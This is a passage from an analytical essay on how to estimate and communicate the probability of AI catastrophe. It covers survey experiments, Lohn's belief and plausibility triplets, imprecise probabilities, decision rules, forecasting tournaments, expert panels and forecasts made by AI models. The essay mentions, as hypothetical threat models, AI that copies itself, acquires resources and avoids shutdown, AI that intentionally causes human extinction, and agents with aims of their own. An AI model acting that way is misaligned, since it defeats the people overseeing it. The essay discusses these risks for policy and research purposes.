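| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
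| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. Whichever headlines they saw, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

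In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought bias, misinformation and lost jobs would matter less, by 0.42 points. Critics predict such a fall, and the result only just missed the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. The fall didn't appear again in Study 3. That study's estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so it is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but not with one of 0.4. The evidence is against a large effect on opinion, though the paper's title is more definite than its results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online commentary, goes further and says the claim about distraction "simply is not true".

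Someone who rates extinction an 8 can still rate deepfakes a 9, but Nordmann was worried about limited resources, such as research grants, column inches and the working hours of ethicists. The ratings don't measure where foundations send their money, which problems young researchers choose or how legislators spend their time. They also record what people thought just after reading five headlines, which is much milder exposure than the public got in September 2026, when Axios described an "online panic" over the odds of extinction.

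Researchers could use that panic for a more direct test. They could compare the number of hearings, bills and grants that dealt with biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs in the year before Coxon resigned with the number in the year after. If those numbers fell while work on extinction grew, the critics would have better evidence than they have had from any survey so far, though researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as the midterm elections.

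## The case for weighing the risk without a single probability

Someone can accept that every budget contains a guess about AI and still object to writing that guess as one number. A percentage alone doesn't show whether it is based on a lot of evidence or almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief by Andrew Lohn from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contains the most detailed version of this objection.

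Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He thinks probability works well for describing randomness but badly for describing ignorance, and that the uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance. He cites a study in which AI models recommended tactical nuclear strikes in 95% of simulated crises. Researchers can rerun the simulations to count how often that happens, but they have no series of real crises from which to count how often leaders take an AI system's advice.

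### A die with three hidden faces

Suppose a die has symbols instead of numbers, and a player has seen only three of its six faces. One has a star and two are blank. She could reasonably give three different answers to three similar questions about the next roll.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How confident can she be that a star will come up? (Belief) | One face of the six definitely has a star | 1/6, or 17% |
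| How likely is a star? (Probability) | One of the three faces she has seen has a star | 1/3, or 33% |
| How far does the evidence leave room for a star? (Plausibility) | Four faces of the six could have a star | 4/6, or 67% |

Belief, in this technical sense, is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between 17% and 67% comes from the three faces she hasn't seen. If she looked at them, all three answers would be the same.

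Lohn writes this state of knowledge as a triplet, [C, N, I], for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The parts add up to one. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and the three answers follow from it:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I
- Probability = C/(C + N)

In ordinary probability, anyone who is 80% sure of something must be 20% sure of the opposite. Lohn uses a murder trial to show why evidence can work differently. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the jury has 80% Belief in his guilt but not 20% Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, the jury has learned nothing from her.

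The probability formula leaves out I. In effect, it assumes that stars are as common on the hidden faces as on the visible ones. A player who thought each hidden face was equally likely to be starred or blank would expect one and a half more stars and would give a probability of 42%, so even the die doesn't have one obviously correct probability.

### What an expert might mean by 25%

Lohn applies this to a study in which a worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Very different states of knowledge could have produced those figures.

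| Possible state of mind | Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Worried, with almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |
| Sceptical, with some ignorance | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 0.1% | about 50% |
| Worried, with the sceptic's Belief | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 25% | about 99.9% |

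A minister should respond differently to the two experts at the top of the table, although both say 25%. The expert who reports no ignorance thinks further research would reveal nothing more about the odds, so the minister should ask her how to reduce them. The other expert thinks hardly anyone knows anything about the odds, which is a good reason to pay for research.

The bottom two rows have the same Belief in catastrophe, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. These two people would gain nothing by arguing about the case for doom, because their disagreement is about the case against it. The sceptic thinks she has a lot of reassuring evidence, and the worried person thinks there is hardly any.

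Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility. He expects that the groups really did differ in Belief, based on the reasons they gave. The worried group pointed to cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

The triplets with almost total ignorance also describe an odd state of mind. To reach 25%, someone whose evidence covers 0.4% of what matters would have to assume that the other 99.6% looks the same. If she instead split her ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, she would say nearly 50%. An expert who says both "25%" and "I know almost nothing" should explain why she didn't say 5% or 50%.

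Plausibility also needs careful handling. Lohn notes that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that lead to more aggressive policy. But a made-up danger that nobody has studied has a Plausibility of 100%, and a minister who looked only at Plausibility would have to treat it as urgent. She also needs Belief, which will be close to zero for some dangers.

Experts may not distinguish between plausibility and probability. Lohn sees it as an advantage that people already use the words "belief" and "plausibility" in conversation, but *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports that people seem to understand plausibility and probability in much the same way and give them similar values. An expert who has just put the probability of a catastrophe at 25% might give a similar figure when asked how plausible it is.

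### Combining two experts

Lohn also shows how to combine experts who disagree. Suppose expert A is 15% certain that a catastrophe will happen and 85% certain that none will, while expert B is 20% certain that one will and 80% certain that none will. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of A's triplet by each part of B's.

| Expert A | Expert B | Product | Meaning |
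|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | Catastrophe, 0.20 | 0.03 | They agree on catastrophe |
| No catastrophe, 0.85 | No catastrophe, 0.80 | 0.68 | They agree on no catastrophe |
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | No catastrophe, 0.80 | 0.12 | Conflict |
| No catastrophe, 0.85 | Catastrophe, 0.20 | 0.17 | Conflict |

The conflict is 0.29. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards it and divides the remaining values by 0.71 (1 − 0.29) so that they sum to one. Belief in catastrophe is then 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 0.042. Plausibility is also 0.042, because neither expert assigned any weight to ignorance. Under Yager's rule, she counts the 0.29 as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

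The rules differ in how they treat contradictions between experts. Dempster's rule assumes both experts are reliable. A catastrophe can't both happen and not happen, so the analyst can drop the contradictory combinations as impossible. Yager's rule is better suited to experts who contradict each other because they know less than they think.

If two experts who say 15% and 20% are independent, their combined estimate is about 4%, because each has brought separate and fairly strong evidence that no catastrophe will happen. Similarly, two witnesses who separately place a suspect in another city do more to clear him than either would alone. But researchers who study AI risk mostly read the same papers and talk to one another, so combining their estimates this way would usually count the same evidence twice. Lohn suggests using logarithmic pooling instead for people who interpret the same evidence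 differently. It gives an answer between the experts' estimates, in this case about 17%.

The answer depends even more on what the experts meant by the rest of their percentages. If A's other 85% and B's other 80% represent ignorance rather than evidence against catastrophe, Belief rises to 32% and Plausibility to 100% under either rule. An analyst could therefore get a Belief of 3% or 32% from the same two statements, and can only find out which is appropriate by asking the experts.

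The choice of rule matters much less if the analyst trusts the experts less. When Lohn treats each expert as only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance, belief is 7.8% under Dempster's rule and 7.6% under Yager's. The results are close because the experts' opinions hardly conflict once most of their weight has moved to ignorance.

Lohn admits that the rules can give paradoxical results. The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes it certain, although each doctor thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning nearly all the weight to ignorance, which is safer but gives the doctors little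 guidance.

Lohn says that no combination rule is right for every case and that the inputs are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable". Experts have had less practice at judging Belief and Plausibility than at giving probabilities, so they may be worse at it. He defends the method mainly as a way to think and communicate more clearly. That is a good reason to ask his two extra questions, which would have improved the public argument about Hubinger's 10%. It is less convincing as a reason to use the combination rules, because a reader who sees "Belief 4.2%" will probably think somebody measured it.

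A simpler way to report ignorance is to give a probability together with a judgment of whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, and say that risk researchers broadly prefer it to other ways of qualifying a probability. Even a careful assessment can be labelled "weak" if there is little data to examine. "10%, weak knowledge" is short enough for a headline, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a figure as well supported as an engineer's estimate of an aeroplane's safety.

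### A range in place of a number

Other critics of single numbers prefer imprecise probabilities. Wilson and colleagues, for example, imagine an evaluator who puts the chance of an AI model giving inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, instead of at 40%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a person's mind to a committee. Each member has an exact probability compatible with the evidence, and the committee as a whole represents what she believes. This lets her distinguish between two coins that would both get 50% if she had to give a single number. If she has watched a fair coin land heads on about half of a hundred tosses, every member says 50%. If she knows nothing about how a coin is weighted, the members' answers range from 0% to 100%.

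But a committee that starts with every possible opinion can't learn anything. Suppose researchers find evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A member who said 50% moves to 91%, but members who said 0% or 100% don't move, so the range is still 0% to 100%. If the members had started between 1% and 99%, the same evidence would have raised the bottom of the range to about 9%. So a person who wants evidence to change her mind has to rule out some probabilities before she sees it.

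The main difficulty is that a wide range may not determine what to do. Suppose a minister's range for extinction is 1% to 99%, the range Hinton gave for an AI takeover. Under the illustrative costs and benefits used earlier, every member of her committee would vote for $1 billion of research grants and a $100 billion safety programme. They would split over a $10 trillion slowdown in AI development, which is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1.25%. If her range were 0.001% to 50%, they would split over all three.

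Defenders reply that this accurately describes her position. If the evidence doesn't settle whether a slowdown is worthwhile, a theory of belief shouldn't imply that it does. That is a fair philosophical point, but the minister still has to vote, and abstaining lets AI development continue at its present speed.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that no ideally rational person would have a range of probabilities. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), he describes a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Elga agrees that it is very natural to put the chance that the next object will be toothpaste at something like "10% to 80%", but he argues that such an answer can't sensibly guide choices.

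Suppose someone offers a woman two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other. She knows about both in advance, cares only about money, and won't learn anything about the weather in between.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Loses $10 | Wins $15 |
| Bet B | Wins $15 | Loses $10 |
| Both bets | Wins $5 | Wins $5 |

Anyone with an exact probability will take at least one of the bets, because A looks good whenever the chance of rain is below 60% and B looks good whenever it is above 40%. Suppose instead her range is 10% to 80%. Some members of her committee like A and others don't, so it seems reasonable for her to refuse it. The same is true of B. She may therefore refuse both and get nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed her $5.

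Elga considers the obvious ways to defend using a range of probabilities. The bettor could act on the middle of her range, 45%, but then she is relying on an exact number after insisting that the evidence doesn't support one. Her range could narrow whenever she acts, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. She could also decide that refusing bet A commits her to accepting bet B. Elga objects that B has the same consequences whether or not anybody offered her A, so refusing A shouldn't affect whether she accepts B.

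Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, answers him with a different rule. The woman judges each option by its worst expected value anywhere in her range, and she takes into account what she will do next. If she refuses A, she will then face B alone. At a 10% chance of rain, B has an expected loss of $7.50, so she will refuse it and finish with nothing. If she accepts A, she will add B, because both bets together guarantee her $5, while A alone has an expected loss of $5 at an 80% chance of rain. She therefore accepts A, since she prefers $5 to nothing. Chandler proves that a person who follows this rule, remembers her choices and expects to stay rational will never refuse both bets, whatever her range.

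According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has since accepted that his argument does not refute every rule of this kind. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions about rational choice were too strong.

The worst-case rule is awkward for AI, however, because it makes a minister choose as if the highest probability in her range were the true one. The expected loss from extinction is greatest at that probability, whether or not the government acts. If her range is 1% to 99%, she will act as if she were 99% sure of extinction, and anyone who persuades her to raise the top of the range can change her policy.

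Even if Elga's argument succeeded, it wouldn't justify the published p(doom) figures. He says that two people with the same evidence might both be rational but hold different exact probabilities. One could say 0.1% and the other 50%, and both would take at least one of his bets. An Effective Altruism Forum post that borrows his title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses his argument against the worry that people who want to do good impartially have no reason to prefer any action to any other. An exact probability does give them a preference, but they need some other reason to trust it.

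### Policies that work across many estimates

Robust decision-making starts with a proposed policy instead of a probability. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method for problems such as climate change and water supply. Analysts test the policy on a computer against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails badly, change it to deal with them, and test it again. They want a policy that does reasonably well in most of the futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

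One common test is regret, or how much worse a policy turns out than the best available choice would have. The table shows the regret for each of the three illustrative measures from the minister's vote, assuming a government can afford only one.

| Measure | Regret if the risk is 0.1% | Regret if it is 1% | Regret if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | None | $0.6 trillion | $69 trillion |
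| Large safety programme | $0.03 trillion | None | $62 trillion |
| Slowdown in AI development | $9.2 trillion | $2.7 trillion | None |

A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret will choose the slowdown, and it can do so without saying which of the three risks is most likely. But the answer still depends on which estimates an analyst thinks are worth testing. If she drops the 10% column as too far-fetched, the best choice becomes the safety programme. If she also drops the 1% column, it becomes the grants.

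The method is more useful when it leads people to a better option. The slowdown is expensive if the risk turns out to be small, so a government could prepare for one without starting it. It might develop ways to monitor the largest training runs and decide in advance which test results would trigger a slowdown. This costs far less than slowing down immediately, and the government could still do so later. But the plan depends on a warning arriving in time, which people who fear a sudden takeover think unlikely. They would want to see how the plan performs in a future without any warning.

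### Scenarios at Shell and in government

Scenario planners write a few contrasting stories about the future and ask managers what they would do in each, rather than scoring policies. The oil company Shell set up a long-range planning group in 1965, using a method that Herman Kahn had developed at RAND, and the group seemed to have anticipated the oil crisis of 1973. According to Roger and Doganova, in *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, Shell's planners wanted to change how managers pictured the world, not to predict the future. Wack (1985), who ran the division responsible during the 1970s, advised managers to accept uncertainty and make it part of their reasoning, because no single correct projection follows from the past. This one famous success is weak evidence for the method, because people seldom write case studies about scenarios that came to nothing.

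Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, values scenario planning because it brings experts and decision makers together to think about hard questions in an organised way. He compares a machine's forecast to an essay a student gets from a language model. The essay may be excellent, but the student hasn't done the thinking that writing it would have required. Similarly, a minister who reads "10%" in a briefing hasn't done the thinking behind the number. If she spends a day working through a scenario in which a powerful model is stolen, she may discover that nobody in her government knows whom to call.

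People can learn from producing numbers as well as from scenarios, provided they do the work themselves. Harford also mentions research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

Scenario planners can't avoid judging likelihood either, because they have time for perhaps four scenarios out of thousands. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, urges planners to include "high impact, low-probability events", which they can only identify by judging how probable events are. Some planners say they choose by plausibility instead. Derbyshire replies that people judge plausibility much as they judge probability, from past events and known possibilities, so this may not help them notice real surprises. A government that rehearses for the theft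 of an AI model but not for an alien landing has judged the theft more likely, and most people would agree.

### Resilience and the forecasts behind it

The resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour don't depend on an agreed probability either. In their 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, they define resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, so a government could justify funding research without first deciding how large the risk is.

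The Knight Institute essay lists several ways to control AI systems besides giving them the right goals. They include audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when something goes wrong. Another is "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. If a company's customer-service agent can't access the payroll, the payroll is protected whether the agent makes a mistake, is taken over by a hacker, or has aims of its own. The company doesn't need to know which of these is most likely. The essay recommends such measures over nonproliferation, or keeping advanced AI in a few hands, which it argues would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

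The argument works well for cheap precautions like these. Anyone who thinks the risk from AI is more than negligible should support them, and so should many people who worry only about ordinary accidents and crime. People disagree about whether these precautions are enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on forecasts to answer that question. In their Knight Institute essay, they say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities, but also that they aim to describe "the median outcome". Even if they use "median" loosely, a government preparing for catastrophe also needs to know how bad the worst 5% of outcomes could be.

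Their timeline is also a forecast. In slides summarising the Knight Institute paper, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", and that on catastrophic risks "we have work to do but we're on track". If he is right, hospitals and power companies have time to improve their defences, but a twenty-year programme will be too late if AI systems become able to overwhelm those defences within a few years.

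The AI Futures Project disputes the forecast of slow adoption. It also objects to labeling some dangers "speculative risk" and then giving them lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor can do this without giving a percentage, but anyone checking whether loss of control belongs in that category will have to ask roughly how likely it is.

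## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

Researchers have asked AI experts, superforecasters, the public and, most recently, AI models how likely an AI catastrophe is. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger works, ran most of these exercises. Everyone in an exercise answers the same question, but the questions differ between exercises, so answers from different exercises are often hard to compare.

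### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Some accounts swap the numbers of superforecasters and experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, does so in her introduction, but her table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

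Participants made individual forecasts, revised them while arguing in teams, and wrote out their reasons. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes for accuracy, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for good written reasons.

Participants in the tournament forecast two outcomes. A "global catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of the people alive died within five years, which today would be over 800 million deaths. "Extinction" included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. The table gives the median probability that AI causes each outcome by a given year.

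| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030, although both groups thought extinction by 2030 was extremely unlikely.

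Participants in the tournament also estimated the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median estimate was 6% among experts from all fields and 1% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Other writers sometimes quote those figures as the risk from AI alone.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They gave low figures but did not dismiss the subject. When the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different extinction risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

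Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

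Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, they described hastily written notes, slow replies and teammates they knew only by username. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said he hadn't noticed anybody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his guess that about half the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful the technology would become this century.

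A survey after the tournament allows a rough check of that guess. The organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
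| By 2100, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

(The first row differs from the main results because it covers only people who answered the later survey.) Assuming that such AI arrives by 2070 raises both groups' estimates, but the experts' estimate is still six times the superforecasters'. On a logarithmic scale, the assumption closes less than a fifth of the gap. Extending the deadline to 2200 makes a much bigger difference. Superforecasters apparently expected any disaster to take longer to arrive, even after people had built such systems.

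The experts may not be typical of their fields, because the tournament appealed to people willing to spend months debating human extinction. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Even among the experts, those who best predicted others' answers gave lower figures. The top fifth of AI experts by that measure, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100.

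### Eight weeks of argument

The institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, writing and holding video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants, who included AI safety researchers.

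The forecasters estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A collapse meant that the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. This definition leaves out a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The 250-fold gap that Lohn discussed is between the starting medians, and it had narrowed to about 167-fold by the end. Neither ratio measures how much experts in general disagree, since the organisers chose these 22 people for their strong disagreement.

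Forecasts also varied widely within each group. The sceptics' final answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%, so the most worried sceptic was closer to the least worried member of the concerned group than to the typical sceptic. Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI, not to anything the sceptics had said.

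Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%.

Their expectations for the 2020s also explained little of the disagreement. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions whose answers might bring the two sides together by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory.

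Rosenberg and colleagues show how little this would help, using two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to only 0.22%, so they would disagree more. If testers didn't find them, Yael would drop to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Both thought this second result was more likely, so learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between them by only about one percentage point.

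The groups disagreed much more about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Many sceptics expected that important jobs would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies would adopt new systems slowly. The sceptics as a group gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

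They also disagreed about what AI would try to do. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. For extinction through people misusing AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics also thought it would be hard to kill everyone, but this explains only part of the gap, because the groups still differed widely on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group gave that a 32% chance and the sceptics 1%.

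The two groups nearly agreed when the organisers asked about a much longer period and a wider range of harms from AI: extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

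(The first three rows don't add up to the last because each figure is a separate median.) The sceptics thought a very bad outcome from AI was quite likely eventually, but they expected it to be less severe than extinction or to come after 2100. One of them said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### A survey of AI researchers

The tournament's 30 or so AI experts are a small sample. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question was about the probability that future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no deadline and included futures in which everyone survives but loses power.

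*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% or that AI researchers put it at 16% on average.

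The wording of the questions also affected the answers. *Expert Opinion*, a wiki page on AI risk, reports that mean answers to similar questions in the survey ranged from 9% to 19.4%. The highest mean came from a question about the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI. Researchers who got this question gave higher answers on average than those asked about the outcome from any AI-related cause, even though the narrower possibility can't be more likely. Mentioning loss of control presumably made the outcome easier to imagine.

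Critics also object that only about 15% of the researchers invited took part. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to fill in a long survey about its future. If the other 85% would have given an average of 2%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 4%, not 16.2%. Nobody knows what they would have said, and the bias could run the other way. The survey shows that hundreds of published AI researchers take the risk seriously, but it is weak evidence for any particular percentage.

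### The expert panel of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys the same experts to track how their views change. In a 2025 paper of the same name, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a carefully chosen group of 339 people from industry, universities and policy. Narayanan, one of the paper's authors, supports forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects.

The panel's ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and asked about the same kind of global catastrophe as the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. AI is just a capable assistant in the slow-progress scenario, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The middle row comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic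 Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The bottom row applies to readers who already expect rapid progress. In that scenario, the experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

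Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and the public have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into imposing safeguards first.

The panel estimated a 5% risk by 2100, less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI advanced quickly in between. The two groups had different members and the institute recruited them differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

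Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The survey asked about an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters mostly expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A global catastrophe would have to kill 16 million times as many people as an event that killed 50, so someone can consistently expect the smaller event and give a global catastrophe a 2% chance.

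### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the institute began asking AI models similar questions. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook takes the median answer of four leading models and updates it weekly. The four at launch were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. On September 10, their median estimate for the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

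These are higher than the human panel's unconditional figures, especially for the later dates. The models' estimates also differed from one another. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The institute also asked each model to assume that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model expected. This raised the estimate for 2030 by a factor of 1.42, to nearly 0.7%.

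The institute argues that the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy on its tests, though those tests cover more ordinary events. But the models' answers are not fully independent of human ones. According to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and reads sources before answering. A search for the chance of an AI catastrophe soon turns up other people's estimates, some of them misreported. For example, the institute's own launch post credits Amodei with a 25% estimate of human extinction, which isn't what he said.

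On November 6, 2026, Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put the AI Impacts question to a larger group of 241 language models from 33 developers, without web access. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied a fifth as much as the human researchers' answers.

This close agreement is less impressive because the models did not reach their answers separately. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, including published surveys and articles about p(doom), and their developers then train them to give acceptable answers. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that they were probably echoing what people had written.

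A standard formula shows how little a crowd adds when its members share the same errors. If n forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), then averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of the 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, the models are equivalent to about two independent forecasters, and at 0.9 they are equivalent to barely more than one. Nobody has measured the correlation for this question because nobody knows the right answer, but the way companies train these models suggests it is high.

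Kauk also found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, a pattern that is harder to explain as simple repetition of published views. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7% at the cheapest prices to 13.2% at the most expensive. The increase may come from better reasoning about the danger, or just from retaining more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone does this, the study is better evidence about the models' training data than about the danger they pose.

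### Where the disagreement comes from

The next table shows how much the median estimate for 2100 varies with the outcome, the assumed pace of progress and the people asked.

| Change | Group | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe instead of extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
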